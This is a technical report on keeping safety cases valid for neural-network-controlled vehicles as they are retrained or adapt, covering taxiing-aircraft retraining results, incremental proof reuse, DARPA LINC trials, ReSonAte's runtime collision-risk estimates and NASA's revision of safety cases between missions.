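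Later work at NASA Ames moved some of the evaluation off the vehicle. In *Dynamic Assurance of Autonomous Systems through Ground Control Software*, Sljivo, Mavridou and colleagues (2024) connect the assurance case to the software that operators already use to monitor a remote system. This approach suits a spacecraft or drone with an operator on the ground better than an aircraft that has 2 seconds to stop.

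In their 2020 experiments, Asaadi and colleagues did not connect the two loops, leaving open how updates within a mission should inform those between missions. If the measure keeps dropping at the same intersection during a run, engineers learn something about the runway, the network or the threshold, and they should update the argument before the next run. In 2024, Denney and Pai returned to the taxiing aircraft with a method for using the record of earlier missions to revise the risk assessment in its safety case.

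## Retraining the taxiing network and learning during operation

The confidence model for the taxiing aircraft assumed that the neural network stayed the same. In a separate study under DARPA's program, Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020) looked for situations in which Boeing's taxiing network failed and then retrained it. *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* reports how the aircraft performed before and after retraining. The figures show why the old network's test results can't be assumed to hold for the retrained one.

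### How the researchers found the failures

The team used VerifAI, a toolkit that generates tests, runs them in a simulator and can use the results to choose further tests. An engineer describes the possible situations in Scenic, a programming language in which a quantity can have a probability distribution instead of a fixed value. For the taxiing system, the Scenic program varied the clouds, the rain, the time of day between 6 am and 6 pm, and the aircraft's starting position and direction. The aircraft could start up to 8 m to either side of the centreline and up to 30 degrees off course. A flight simulator rendered the camera images and simulated the aircraft's movement while the system steered for 30 seconds, so each test covered the controller as well as the network.

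Boeing wanted the aircraft to stay within 1.5 m of the line at all times. Many runs started further away, so Fremont and colleagues gave the aircraft 10 seconds to get within 1.5 m and required it to stay there afterwards. Boeing at first withheld the list of training images so that the testers at Berkeley would not know where the gaps in the training data were. After drawing their first conclusions, the testers learned the training details, trained their own copy of the network and repeated the experiments. The published figures come from that copy.

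In more than 4,000 random runs, the aircraft met the requirement 55.2% of the time and left the runway 9.1% of the time. It performed consistently badly in the dim light of early morning. It also veered off at about 1,450 m along the runway, where a second runway crosses the first and interrupts the painted markings.

A less obvious problem appeared on clear afternoons, when performance varied from hour to hour despite good light. The researchers noticed that the aircraft's own shadow moved across the camera's view then. They repeated the runs with shadows switched off in the simulator, and the fluctuations disappeared. To check whether the controller was also at fault, they reran the failed runs using the aircraft's true position and heading instead of the network's estimates. The aircraft then met the requirement every time, which indicated that the network had caused the failures.

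### Better on average, worse in places

Fremont and colleagues trained new versions with the same number of images and the same training settings as the original.

| Version | Training images | Met the requirement | Left the runway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Boeing's selection | 55.2% | 9.1% |
| Generic | Random sample from the test scenarios | 82% | 3.9% |
| Evenly spread | Even sample from the test scenarios | 83% | 0.6% |
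| Specialised | Extra images from the intersection and the start of the runway | 86% | 0.5% |

The generic and evenly spread versions no longer had trouble with particular times of day or types of cloud, but they still had trouble at the intersection. The specialised version did better there, though the aircraft still typically strayed several metres from the line. On the rest of the runway, the specialised version did worse than the other two retrained versions. An assurance case that cited only the rise from 83% to 86% would hide this worse performance.

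The team also trained the generic version further with 20% more images. Its score rose from 82% to 85% when the extra images were of the same general kind, but fell to 73% when they were of the intersection. An engineer who had just discovered the intersection failure might well have collected more images of the intersection.

The measured gains over the original network probably overstate the real improvement somewhat. The new training images and the tests came from the same Scenic program, while Boeing had chosen the original images separately. Part of the gain may therefore come from a closer match between training and testing, which might not carry over to a real runway. Fremont and colleagues say that a 14% failure rate is clearly too high for a safety-critical system, and that the network is a prototype that Boeing did not intend to deploy.

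### Which evidence survives

Whether a piece of evidence is still valid after retraining depends on whether it relies on the network's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) or on the training data.

| Evidence | After retraining | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Test scores | Produce again | They describe the old weights |
| Test scenarios and known failures | Keep and rerun | The situations are the same, but the new network may fail elsewhere |
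| Controller test with true positions | Keep | The network took no part in it |
| Finding that shadows cause failures | Repeat | It describes the old network's errors |
| Proof about the network | Check again, perhaps reusing parts | The proof depends on the weights |
| Monitor for unfamiliar images | Refit and reset the threshold | The training data, its point of comparison, has changed |
| Confidence model | Check and probably refit | It includes the old network's pattern of errors |
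| System-level argument | Keep the structure and recheck claims about the network | The hazards and safeguards may be the same, but their probabilities may differ |

The last row is easy to get wrong because retraining can raise the overall risk without changing any box in the diagram. Suppose the argument is that a trusted backup takes over whenever the monitor raises an alarm. Retraining does not affect the backup, so evidence that the backup can steer the aircraft still holds. But the new network may have more failures that trigger no alarm, and the backup would not take over for those.

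Repeating the simulator tests takes fairly little effort, since 4,000 runs of 30 seconds add up to about 33 hours of simulated taxiing. Repeating physical trials or mathematical proofs takes much more, though researchers have found ways to reuse some of the work from earlier proofs.

### Reusing a proof on new weights

A proof can cover every input within a stated range, rather than one input at a time as a test does. Cheng and Yan (2020), in *Continuous Safety Verification of Neural Networks*, start from a proof that gives, for each layer of the network, a set containing every value the layer could produce and usually some that it couldn't. The last set lies inside the range of safe outputs.

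After retraining, the old sets can serve again if the new weights pass these checks:

- Every allowed input, after the new first layer, falls inside the first old set.
- Every value in an old set, after the next new layer, falls inside the next old set.
- Every value in the second-to-last old set, after the new last layer, is a safe output.

If all the checks pass, no allowed input can lead to an unsafe output, because each layer keeps the values inside the set that the next check starts from. Reusing the old proof is sound because it supplies only the sets, and every check uses the new weights. Each check involves a single layer, so they can all run in parallel.

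In a small invented example, a network's input lies between 0 and 1, its first layer multiplies by 2, its second multiplies by 3, and its output must not exceed 7. The old proof used a bound of 2.2 on the first layer's result, which limits the output to 6.6. If retraining changes the multipliers to 2.1 and 3.1, the first layer gives at most 2.1, which is within 2.2, and 3.1 × 2.2 = 6.82, which is below 7, so the proof carries over. If retraining instead gives 2.3 and 3, the first check fails even though the network is safe, since its output is at most 2.3 × 3 = 6.9. The engineer then has to raise that bound to 2.3 and repeat the second check.

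Cheng and Yan repair larger networks in a similar way. They widen a set and compute the resulting sets forward until one fits inside an old set. If none fits, the engineers have to verify the whole network from scratch.

They also consider a change in the environment that widens the range of inputs while the network stays the same. In their example, the old proof covers values of a neuron up to 12. When the upper limit of the inputs rises from 1 to 1.1, a quick estimate puts the neuron's maximum at 12.4, which is above that limit. An exact calculation shows that the neuron never exceeds 6.2, so the old proof still holds.

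Cheng and Yan tried both methods on a one-tenth-scale car that follows a track using a camera. Checking each of four retrained networks took 4% to 38% of the original time. These figures cover only the slowest of the parallel checks, so the saving in total computation was smaller. Their headline figure of 0.16% comes from a wider input range with no retraining. The proofs left out the layers that process the image, mainly because existing tools could not handle the full network. The team kept those layers fixed during retraining.

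*Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues, 2023) reuses a different part of the proof. Its tool, IVAN, works with networks built from ReLU units, which pass on positive values and turn negative ones into zero. When a verifier cannot prove a property directly, it picks a unit and considers two cases, one with a negative input to that unit and one without. Each case is easier to analyse, and the verifier keeps splitting, building a tree of cases, until it has proved every case or found a counterexample.

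The input to a unit is either negative or it isn't, whatever the weights are, so the cases at the ends of the tree always cover every possibility. IVAN can therefore start with the old cases and analyse each one using the new weights. If it can no longer prove a case, it splits that case further. The two networks must have the same architecture, or the units in the old tree would not match those in the new network. In the paper's small example, a fresh proof takes nine analyses. Reusing the tree cuts this to five, and removing an unhelpful split cuts it to three.

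For changes to the last layer alone, Ugare and colleagues prove how far the weights can move before the old tree might stop being enough. In simplified form, the condition is

size of the weight change ≤ spare margin ÷ largest signal entering the last layer,

where the size is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. If the old proof had a margin of 0.5 and the largest signal had a size of 10, a change of up to 0.05 would be safe.

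The main experiments tested IVAN after rounding a network's weights to lower precision, not after retraining. Rounding usually changes a network less than retraining does. Depending on the network, IVAN was 1.9 to 4.4 times as fast as proving from scratch after rounding to 16 bits, and 1.3 to 2 times as fast after rounding to 8 bits. The speedup will probably shrink further after substantial retraining, but the proof will still be valid if it succeeds.

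Reusing earlier verification work sometimes saves no time. *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks* (Das, Ugare and colleagues, 2026) studies stored pieces of proof that let a verifier skip a network's later layers. If a piece sits after the third of seven layers and fits one query in five, it saves 0.2 × 4/7, or about 11%, of the work, and making and searching the stored pieces may take more work than that. The study mostly concerns many queries about one network, but engineers face the same trade-off after retraining. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) describes speed-ups of up to 1.9 times from storing combinations of unit states that cannot occur. Retraining could make those combinations possible, so the method as described is sound only while the network stays the same.

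Engineers could also try to prove that the new network behaves like the old one. *Revisiting Differential Verification* (Teuber, Kern et al., 2024) develops such proofs for networks that engineers have validated, then pruned and perhaps retrained before deployment. This suits an update meant to make a network smaller or faster. An update meant to correct the network's behaviour at runway intersections must change that behaviour, so an equivalence proof could at best cover the other situations.

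For the taxiing network, a more basic difficulty is stating what to prove. A verifier needs a mathematical description of the allowed inputs, such as every image within a small distance of a given one. Nobody has a comparable description of every image a camera could take of a runway in the morning. Proofs about small changes to known images would be useful evidence, but they would not have covered the runway intersection unless somebody had thought to include images of it.

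### Limiting the update in advance

The methods above check a new network after training. *Provably Safe Model Updates* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues, 2025) instead finds a region of weights around the current ones where every network's average error on an earlier task stays below a chosen limit. Engineers can then train the network by any method, and software moves weights that leave the region back to its edge. In the simplest version, each weight has its own minimum and maximum, so a weight with a certified range of 0.2 to 0.4 is set to 0.4 if training would raise it to 0.5.

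This guarantee is partly statistical because the researchers estimate the error from a finite sample. With 10,000 independent test images and 99% confidence, their formula requires a safety margin of about 1.5 percentage points, so certifying an error rate of at most 10% requires a calculated worst case of 8.5% or less on the sample.

A certified region could have guarded against the kind of loss that Fremont and colleagues saw when extra intersection images reduced the score to 73%. But the method does not guarantee that the network will learn the new task, and too small a region may prevent it from learning much. The bounds also get looser in deeper networks, which can leave the early layers almost frozen. In one experiment, on photographs of objects and animals, the researchers retrained only the last layer. Even a valid certificate limits only the average error, so a network that satisfies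 it could still fail at every intersection.

A certified region could in principle also support online learning, because it covers any update that stays inside it. The method in *SafeAdapt* (2026) moves the weights back into a certified region after every learning step, so no step can break the safety property proved for the original task. If the environment changes in a way the original task did not include, the certificate may no longer be relevant.

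*Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair* (Lv, Wang and colleagues, 2026) addresses a change of that sort. The method starts with a barrier certificate, a mathematical function that proves a controlled system will stay out of unsafe regions. When a new obstacle appears, the method repairs the certificate near the obstacle and keeps the rest. If that fails, it changes the controller and the certificate together, and as a last resort it retrains locally. Lv, Wang and colleagues report that the method is on average 17.3 times faster than retraining in cases where both work. They intend these updates to happen while the system runs, so the later stages amount to online learning accompanied by a safety proof.

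### How much of Assured Autonomy learned in use

DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational test office, describes the program as covering systems that update their knowledge by learning while they operate. But the taxiing networks stayed fixed during each run, and DARPA did not report any learning during operation in the other first-phase demonstrations.

Some teams may have gone further. *Assured Learning*, from the software company Galois, describes plans to generate assurance cases in response to new observations and to reassess the level of assurance when a design assumption fails. Galois also hoped to enable systems to learn from their mistakes, but the description contains no results. DARPA does not appear to have published a count of projects in which a component kept learning in use. Judging by the published experiments discussed here, online learning was a much smaller part of the work than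 the program's goals suggested.

### Learning Introspective Control

DARPA made online learning the main subject of a later program. Its call for proposals, *Learning Introspective Control (LINC)* (2021), describes software that helps keep a vehicle under control after damage or a modification its designers did not foresee. The software compares the vehicle's behaviour with a learned model of it. If the two differ enough to threaten stability, the software updates the control law, the rule that turns commands and sensor readings into movements. DARPA wanted the software to keep relearning the model as the vehicle changed, because nobody can train a system in advance for every unexpected change.

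The first tests were to use a small tracked robot with a water tank on top. Testers could drain the tank by remote control to shift the load, or switch off some of the robot's sensors. DARPA planned to judge the results by how long the robot took to finish the course and how often it tipped over or otherwise failed.

*MAGIC-VFM* (2024) covers one team's LINC exercises at Sandia National Laboratories in 2023. The testers artificially degraded the vehicle's tracks, and the controller adjusted parameters in real time to compensate. After a very short adjustment, the driver could barely notice the fault. The planning software also used the corrected model, which helped the vehicle avoid the walls of the course.

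In late 2025, Aurora Flight Sciences, a Boeing company, worked with MIT researchers to test its LINC controller on boats. A 1.5 m uncrewed boat had to hold its position beside a 5 m boat, as a ship does when it takes on supplies at sea. The team introduced wind, a failed thruster and simulated suction like that which can draw two ships together. In the assisted mode, a person steered while the software compensated for these hazards. In the guided mode, the person set the speed and position and the software steered.

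| Control | Time in the safe zone | Reduction in recovery time |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | 63% | Baseline |
| AI-assisted | 82% | 34% |
| AI-guided | 94% | 61% |

The 34% figure comes from the trade publication Unmanned Systems Technology, and the others also appear in Aurora's account. The improvement is large, but these figures cannot show how much of it came from learning. In guided mode, software took over the steering as well as adapting to hazards, and an ordinary autopilot with fixed settings might also have beaten a human operator. Neither account compares the system with such an autopilot or gives the number of runs. The figures also don't show how far the boat strayed during the 6% of the time it was outside the zone, which matters a great deal when the danger is a collision.

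The adaptation appears to have had no assurance case. Aurora does not mention one, and neither does *LINC*, DARPA's official page for the program. DARPA did not ask for one in its call for proposals, which describes the technical work and the tests. The team may have had an ordinary safety plan for the trial, but that would not be an argument that the controller stays safe as it learns.

The closest thing in the program's design is a set of operating limits that the software keeps recalculating and sends to the operator, for example that a certain turn of the wheel is still safe. These limits come from the same learned model as the control law. If the model is wrong, the vehicle may steer badly while the display indicates that it is operating safely. An assurance case would therefore need a safeguard that does not depend on the model. Recovery time is some evidence about the learning process,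 but the boat trials measured it only for hazards that the team had chosen to introduce.

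## Risk estimates that update while a simulated car drives

The confidence model for the taxiing aircraft gave the probability that the aircraft was close to the centreline, not the probability of an accident. *ReSonAte* (Hartsell, Ramakrishna and colleagues, 2021), by a Vanderbilt University team in the same DARPA program, describes software that estimates a self-driving car's expected collisions per minute in its current conditions and updates the estimate as the car drives. Karsai, in *Assessing Robustness and Resilience of AI*, says the wider project's aim is to make assurance argumentation "a dynamic, operational concept".

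The main experiments used CARLA, an open-source simulator of city driving. The weather, the traffic and the condition of the sensors changed during the runs, but the car's neural network did not learn.

### A bow-tie whose numbers change

The work starts at design time with an ordinary hazard analysis. Engineers list the ways components can fail, the available monitors and the relevant features of the environment, then draw a bow-tie diagram for each hazard. Hartsell and colleagues drew one for a car that meets an obstruction in the road:

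- Threats: a pedestrian crosses the road, or another vehicle is in the car's path.
- Barrier: the neural network, which plans the car's path from camera images, slows the car in time.
- Hazardous event: the car approaches the obstruction at an unsafe speed.
- Barrier: an automatic emergency brake, which uses radar, overrides the network.
- Consequence: a collision.

In ReSonAte, the rate of each threat and each barrier's probability of success depend on the current state. The state consists of the failures present in the system, the environmental conditions and the readings of the runtime monitors. For example, rain makes the emergency brake less reliable because it adds noise to the simulated radar.

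For a known state s, a threat reaches the consequence only if every barrier on the way fails:

R(consequence | s) = R(threat | s) × (1 − P(barrier 1 succeeds | s)) × (1 − P(barrier 2 succeeds | s)) × …

R is a rate, such as events per minute. When several threats lead to the same hazardous event, the software adds the rates at which they cause it, then applies the remaining barriers.

Suppose a stopped vehicle blocks the lane 0.5 times per minute (all numbers here are invented). The network slows the car in time in 90% of these encounters, and the emergency brake prevents a collision in 80% of the rest. The collision rate is then 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.01 per minute, or one collision every 100 minutes. If the radar fails, the brake prevents none of these collisions, and the rate rises to 0.5 × 0.1 × 1 = 0.05 per minute, or one every 20 minutes.

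| Conditions (invented) | Network succeeds | Brake succeeds | Collisions per minute | Chance of a collision within a minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.01 | 1.0% |
| Unfamiliar images | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.04 | 3.9% |
| Radar failure | 0.9 | 0 | 0.05 | 4.9% |
| Both | 0.6 | 0 | 0.20 | 18% |

The last column is 1 − e^(−rate × time), which assumes that collisions occur at random with a steady average rate (a Poisson distribution).

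### From a high risk to a safe stop

The risk estimates connect to the assurance case through a goal about residual risk, such as "the remaining risk of collision is acceptable". Engineers assign each consequence a severity class, which has a maximum acceptable rate. In an ordinary safety case, they estimate the residual risk once and compare it with this limit. ReSonAte repeats the comparison while the vehicle operates.

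If the limit in the invented example is 0.03 collisions per minute, the goal holds under normal conditions. When the radar fails, the estimate rises to 0.05, the software marks the goal as invalid, and the car follows its contingency plan and stops. As with the taxiing aircraft, the argument stays the same, so a regulator could approve the limit and the response in advance.

A car that stops in a traffic lane may be hit from behind, a risk that a bow-tie about obstructions ahead does not include. Hartsell and colleagues name stopping as the car's contingency action, but their published results cover only the risk estimates. They do not report how often a goal became invalid or whether stopping prevented collisions, and they list using the estimates to trigger contingency plans as future work.

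### Filling in the probabilities

To find out how well a barrier works, the team simulated many encounters with one threat and left out the other threats. They used 300 scenarios to test the barrier meant to keep an encounter with another vehicle in the lane from becoming an unsafe approach. Each scenario had one such encounter, with varying weather and faults.

For a condition such as "the left camera is blurred", the team counted the n scenes in which it held and the k scenes in which the barrier also failed. They then used Laplace's rule of succession:

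P(barrier succeeds | condition) = 1 − (k + 1)/(n + 2).

This is equivalent to adding one imaginary successful scene and one imaginary failed scene to the data. With no data, the estimate is 0.5. With 4 failures in 50 scenes, it is 1 − 5/52, or about 0.90, and with no failures in 50 scenes it is about 0.98. The rule never gives a probability of exactly 0 or 1, so a barrier is not rated as perfect just because it had no failures in a small number of scenes.

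The network's success depends on six yes/no detectors, for blur and for blocked views on each of three cameras, as well as on a monitor for unfamiliar images. Six detectors have 64 possible combinations of readings, so 300 scenarios would leave fewer than five for each. Hartsell and colleagues therefore estimated the effect of each condition separately and combined the results. If m conditions are independent of each other, both in general and among the barrier's successes, then

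P(success | all conditions) = product of the m separate probabilities ÷ P(success)^(m − 1).

For example, suppose the network succeeds 80% of the time overall, 60% with a blurred camera and 50% in strong glare. The formula gives 0.6 × 0.5 ÷ 0.8 = 0.375 for blur and glare together. But if the network succeeds 95% of the time under each of two good conditions, the formula gives 0.95 × 0.95 ÷ 0.8 = 1.13 for both together. A probability cannot exceed 1, so this result means the conditions are not independent. A smaller error of the same kind would go unnoticed because the result would still be believable.

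The team also reused the probabilities for vehicles for the barrier against pedestrians, because the network seemed about equally good at recognising both.

### A running measure of strangeness

The monitor for unfamiliar images uses an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses an image and then tries to reconstruct it. The team trained it on 6,000 images from clear and rainy scenes. It should reconstruct similar images well and unfamiliar ones badly, so the monitor uses the reconstruction error to score how unfamiliar an image is.

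A raw error is hard to interpret, so engineers use a statistical method called conformal prediction to rank it against the errors for familiar images set aside for calibration. A new image's p-value is the share of calibration images with an error at least as large. If 20 of 1,000 calibration images have errors that large, the p-value is 0.02. Familiar images should produce p-values spread evenly between 0 and 1, while unfamiliar ones produce many small values.

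One small p-value is weak evidence that an image is unfamiliar, because one familiar image in 50 will have a p-value of 0.02 or less. The monitor therefore combines p-values in a running product called a martingale. In one version, each p-value p multiplies the total by 0.5/√p. A p-value of 0.25 leaves the total unchanged, 1 halves it, and 0.01 multiplies it by 5. Familiar images have evenly spread p-values, for which this factor averages 1, so they don't tend to increase the total, whereas five images in a row with a p-value of 0.01 multiply it by 3,125.

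The method assumes that p-values are independent, which is not true for video because consecutive frames resemble each other. A harmless but slightly unusual scene can therefore keep raising the total with each frame. *Real-time Out-of-distribution Detection in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* (Cai and Koutsoukos, 2020) presents two versions of a monitor that address this problem. One generates several variations of the current image and computes a p-value for each, so it does not need earlier frames. The other uses a different learned score and only a short window of recent frames.

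Cai and Koutsoukos tested both versions on 200 simulated emergency stops. The training images contained only light rain, and in 92 of the runs the rain became heavier than that. With ten variations per image, the monitor detected all 92 and raised no false alarms in the other 108 runs. The average delay was about 19 frames, or just under a second. The cars started braking from 90 to 100 km/h, or at least 25 m per second. Cai and Koutsoukos also searched for alarm settings that kept the delay short, apparently on the same runs, so new runs might give worse results.

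Other kinds of unfamiliarity are harder to detect. In *Assurance Monitoring in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, Koutsoukos reports a test of a related monitor on airport images from Boeing. The monitor had learned from aircraft and ground vehicles and had to treat people as unknown. The area under its detection curve was about 0.85, which means that it rated a random image of a person as stranger than a random familiar image about 85% of the time.

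In another experiment, Cai and Koutsoukos painted lines on a simulated road to mislead a self-driving car. Their monitor raised an alarm in all 105 runs, but the car crashed in only 69. ReSonAte suits this kind of evidence better than a simple alarm does, because it lowers a barrier's probability of success as strangeness increases. The ReSonAte team fitted a smooth curve to the simulated encounters to determine how much to lower it. In a version published the following year, the curve's contribution to the network's success is 0.57 when the monitor reads 0, 0.33 when it reads 20 and 0.01 when it reads 100.

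### Estimated risk and actual collisions

To check the estimates, the team ran the car through 46 scenes with different amounts of cloud, rain and standing water. They also added glare, blurred some images and blocked parts of others. According to the paper, the team had also used a few of the 46 scenes to fit the probabilities, so the check was not fully independent.

In one run, conditions were good until the team brightened the images at 27 seconds, and the car hit something at 38 seconds. The team repeated the one-minute drive 20 times for six scenes of increasing difficulty and averaged the results.

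| Scene | Estimated collisions per minute | Observed collisions per minute |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.38 | 0.42 |
| 2 | 0.36 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.84 | 0.62 |
| 4 | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 1.15 | 1.05 |
| 6 | 1.96 | 1.67 |

This is good agreement. With 20 runs per scene, chance alone could explain all six differences.

Over all 608 runs, the car averaged 0.829 collisions per minute. The team tested whether ReSonAte's changing estimate predicted the number of collisions in each run better than this fixed average. They compared log likelihoods, the logarithm of the probability that each method assigned to what happened. The changing estimate scored higher, at −709.8 against −740.7 for the fixed average. The difference is very unlikely to be luck, especially since the fixed average was calculated from the same collisions it had to predict, which gave it an advantage. But ReSonAte assigned only about 5%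 more probability than the fixed average to the outcome of a typical run. The estimate is useful for telling dangerous conditions from safer ones, but much less useful for predicting whether a particular drive will end in a crash.

The team also fitted straight lines to the results. For all the data, the line was

observed rate = 0.283 + 0.520 × estimated rate,

so an estimate of 2 collisions per minute corresponded to about 1.3 in practice. Hartsell and colleagues point out that ReSonAte overestimates the risk at this end. For estimates up to 1, the line was 0.159 + 0.848 × the estimated rate, which is closer to a perfect match. But at an estimate of 0.2 this line gives 0.33, about 1.6 times as many collisions as predicted. An underestimate at the low end is more worrying, because that is where the limit for an acceptable car would be. Part of the effect may be statistical, since random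 errors in the estimates make a fitted line flatter.

These cars crashed about 50 times per hour of driving, so almost any reasonable safety limit would have barred them from driving. Agreement at that rate does not show that ReSonAte could distinguish one collision per million hours from ten per million hours.

The calculation took only 0.3 milliseconds, but the monitors that supply its inputs took far longer. The time for one cycle of the driving software rose from 0.024 to 0.217 seconds, so a car at 50 km/h would travel about 3 m per cycle instead of 0.3 m. The share of the graphics processor's memory in use rose from 47% to 87%. Both increases came mainly from the monitors, especially the autoencoder.

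### Do the barriers fail independently?

The propagation equation is correct only if the barriers fail independently once the state is known. Including the state makes this assumption much more plausible. Heavy rain, for example, can weaken both the network and the emergency brake, but the equation uses the rainy-weather probability for each. Using separate sensors, cameras and radar, also supports the assumption.

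The assumption fails when barriers share a cause of failure that is not part of the state. In the simulated car, the same component turns the network's planned path into steering and speed commands and carries out the emergency brake's override. If it crashes, both barriers may fail at once.

Shared faults matter more as the barriers improve. In the invented example, both barriers fail together in 2 encounters out of 100, so a shared fault in 1 encounter out of 10,000 would barely change the total. If each barrier failed only once in 1,000 encounters, multiplying the two rates would give one double failure in a million, and the same shared fault would make the true figure about 100 times as high.

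A related problem arises when the software is unsure of the state. ReSonAte then weights each possible state by its probability, but the published formula averages the rate of the hazardous event and the brake's failure probability separately, then multiplies the two averages. Suppose dry and wet roads are equally likely. On dry roads, 0.2 unsafe approaches occur per minute and the brake fails 10% of the time, while on wet roads the figures are 1 per minute and 50%. The formula gives 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18 collisions per minute. The true average is 0.26, because the brake fails more often on wet roads, where unsafe approaches are also more common. The CARLA experiments avoided this problem by assuming that the car knew the weather exactly, which a real car would not.

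*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) similarly warns that simplified accident models can be inaccurate when several probabilities depend on a common variable.

### Hazards missing from the list

ReSonAte adds up only the threats that engineers have listed, so a missing threat counts as one that never happens. The CARLA study used one hazard with two threats, which was reasonable because the team controlled what appeared in the simulated streets. On a real street, fallen cargo or an open manhole could cause an accident while the estimate stayed low. The monitor for unfamiliar images would help if the object looked strange enough, but it would only reduce confidence in the network, not add the missing threat.

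*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* states that no screening method its authors know of can claim to find every hazard. The diagram is also limited because it represents accidents as straight chains of events. Hartsell and colleagues consider this sufficient for many common hazards, but an accident caused by a combination of two events that are harmless on their own, such as a lane closure and a slightly wrong map, would be hard to represent.

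### Estimating failures that almost never happen

With no failures in n scenes, Laplace's rule gives a failure probability of 1/(n + 2). For 300 scenes, this is about 1 in 300, even if the barrier fails only once in 10,000 encounters. This overestimate is safe but could make the car stop constantly. The rule can also underestimate the risk. A barrier that fails 1% of the time has about a 5% chance of completing 300 scenes without a failure, in which case the estimate would be about a third of the true value.

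To estimate a failure rate of one in a million, the team would need about a million scenes without a failure. At one minute per scene, that is nearly two years of simulated driving for one barrier in one condition. Hartsell and colleagues acknowledge that random sampling worked for them because their prototypes failed often, and suggest deliberately searching for dangerous conditions when testing more reliable systems.

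Ramakrishna, Luo and colleagues (2022) built such a search in *Risk-Aware Scene Sampling for Dynamic Assurance of Autonomous Systems*, scoring each scene with ReSonAte's estimates and a count of traffic violations. One method searched near the dangerous scenes it had already found. Another fitted a Gaussian process to the scores and chose scenes where the predicted risk was high or uncertain. Of the 250 scenes each method produced, 83% counted as high-risk for the first method and 92% for the second, compared with 66% for random sampling. The second method took about 15 hours, nearly three times as long as random sampling.

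ReSonAte's own estimate partly determines which scenes count as high-risk, so these percentages partly measure how well the search finds scenes that ReSonAte rates as dangerous. Actual violations remained rare. Ramakrishna and colleagues attribute this to the quality of the network and the emergency brake, but both are barriers in the bow-tie, so the risk estimate should already have included their success. However, the violations in the score were mostly offences such as running red lights, so they are only an indirect check on an estimate of collisions. A search that favours dangerous scenes also produces a biased sample, and engineers have to correct for the bias before using the sample to estimate how often a barrier fails in normal driving.

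The team also retrained the network with 50 of the high-risk scenes. The number of test scenes with violations then fell from 11 to 6 out of 80, though the drop could be due to chance. The barrier probabilities would need refitting after this retraining, like the taxiing aircraft's confidence model.

### Acting on the estimate

A car that has stopped also needs a rule for when to continue. *Dynamic Safety Assurance of Autonomous Cyber-Physical Systems*, a Vanderbilt dissertation, treats risk estimation as a step between detecting a broken assumption and choosing a response. *Dynamic Simplex* (Luo, Ramakrishna and colleagues, 2023) addresses the response, using a simulated car that switches between a fast learned controller and a cautious one. The software decides whether to switch to the cautious controller by comparing the two controllers' immediate scores, so that it can protect the car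 quickly. Before switching back, it simulates many possible futures and penalizes frequent switching. Luo and colleagues report fewer collisions and better performance than with existing methods.

Here the likelihood of a collision comes from a neural network trained on earlier simulations rather than from a bow-tie diagram, so it is harder to trace to a hazard or barrier in the safety case. The software also weighs that likelihood against speed, so a large enough gain in speed could justify a higher risk, which ReSonAte's fixed limit does not allow.

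*Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance, 2025), from the German institute fortiss, describes a different model for automated parking. The researchers use a hazard analysis to find which conditions affect the car's detection of obstacles, then build a Bayesian network from them. During operation, the network estimates safety and gives a variance, which indicates how uncertain the estimate is. ReSonAte gives a single rate, and its developers list confidence bounds as future work. For a given limit on the collision rate, an estimate of 0.02 collisions per minute might be acceptable if the likely range is 0.01 to 0.03, but not if the range extends to 0.2.

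Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance also use simulation data to refine the operational design domain, the conditions in which the system may operate. They learn the boundaries with a decision tree, and some of its rules look odd. If the fog value means visibility in metres, as it does elsewhere in their paper, one rule allows the car to drive fast in heavy rain when visibility is below about 2,600 m but not when the air is clearer. An engineer should catch such a rule before a car uses it, and errors like this are easier to find in a short list of rules than in a neural network.

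## Revising a NASA safety case between missions

ReSonAte updates its estimated collision rates as the car drives, but it calculates them using barrier probabilities from earlier simulations. If a barrier works less well in service than in the simulator, the estimates stay wrong until somebody revises those probabilities.

Denney and colleagues outlined a method for such revisions in their 2023 talk, and Denney and Pai developed it for the taxiing aircraft in 2024. Between missions, engineers count how often a safeguard failed and update its probability of working. They then recompute the probability of an accident and compare it with the approved level of risk. The aircraft's in-mission confidence score covers about the next 2 seconds, whereas this revision can use data from many taxi operations across a fleet.

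### Practical drift

The method is mainly meant to catch practical drift, a gradual loss of safety margin that nobody notices because each step seems harmless. Suppose an airport wants aircraft to spend less time on the runway. In clear weather on a wide, dry runway, operators let the taxiing system stray a little further from the centreline before a safeguard takes over. Nothing bad happens, so they keep the new setting and later loosen another safeguard. Denney and Pai compare this to driving above the speed limit to keep up with traffic, which isn't always unsafe but is generally riskier.

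When accidents are rare, an accident-free record is weak evidence against drift. If the overrun rate rose from one per million operations to one per 100,000, the fleet would still have about a 90% chance of completing its next 10,000 operations without an overrun.

Denney and Pai use the term only for changes inside the system and treat changes in the operating environment separately. In their example, people change a setting. The neural network is not retrained and does not learn during operation, although retraining or learning could also shift the risk away from what the regulator approved.

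### From a sensor reading to a claim

Denney and Pai's group writes assurance cases with software called AdvoCATE (Assurance Case Automation Toolset). It links the hazard list, requirements, evidence, bow-tie diagrams and argument, so an engineer can trace a claim to the safeguards behind it. NASA says DARPA's Assured Autonomy program paid for part of the work. In NASA's *New Tool for Developing Safety Assurance Cases* (2020), the developers already hoped to update a safety case "as you learn more in the mission".

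To connect a case to operational data, Denney and Pai added three kinds of record:

- A measure is something directly observable about the system, its environment or its development, such as the aircraft's distance from the centreline.
- A metric is a value calculated from measures or other metrics, such as the number of times a safeguard failed. It can cover the latest mission or the system's whole life.
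- An indicator is a metric with a threshold and an exposure, which is the period or number of events over which the threshold applies.

Engineers link each indicator to the parts of the safety case that depend on it. These parts may be barriers or events in a bow-tie diagram, claims or assumptions in the argument, requirements, or evidence.

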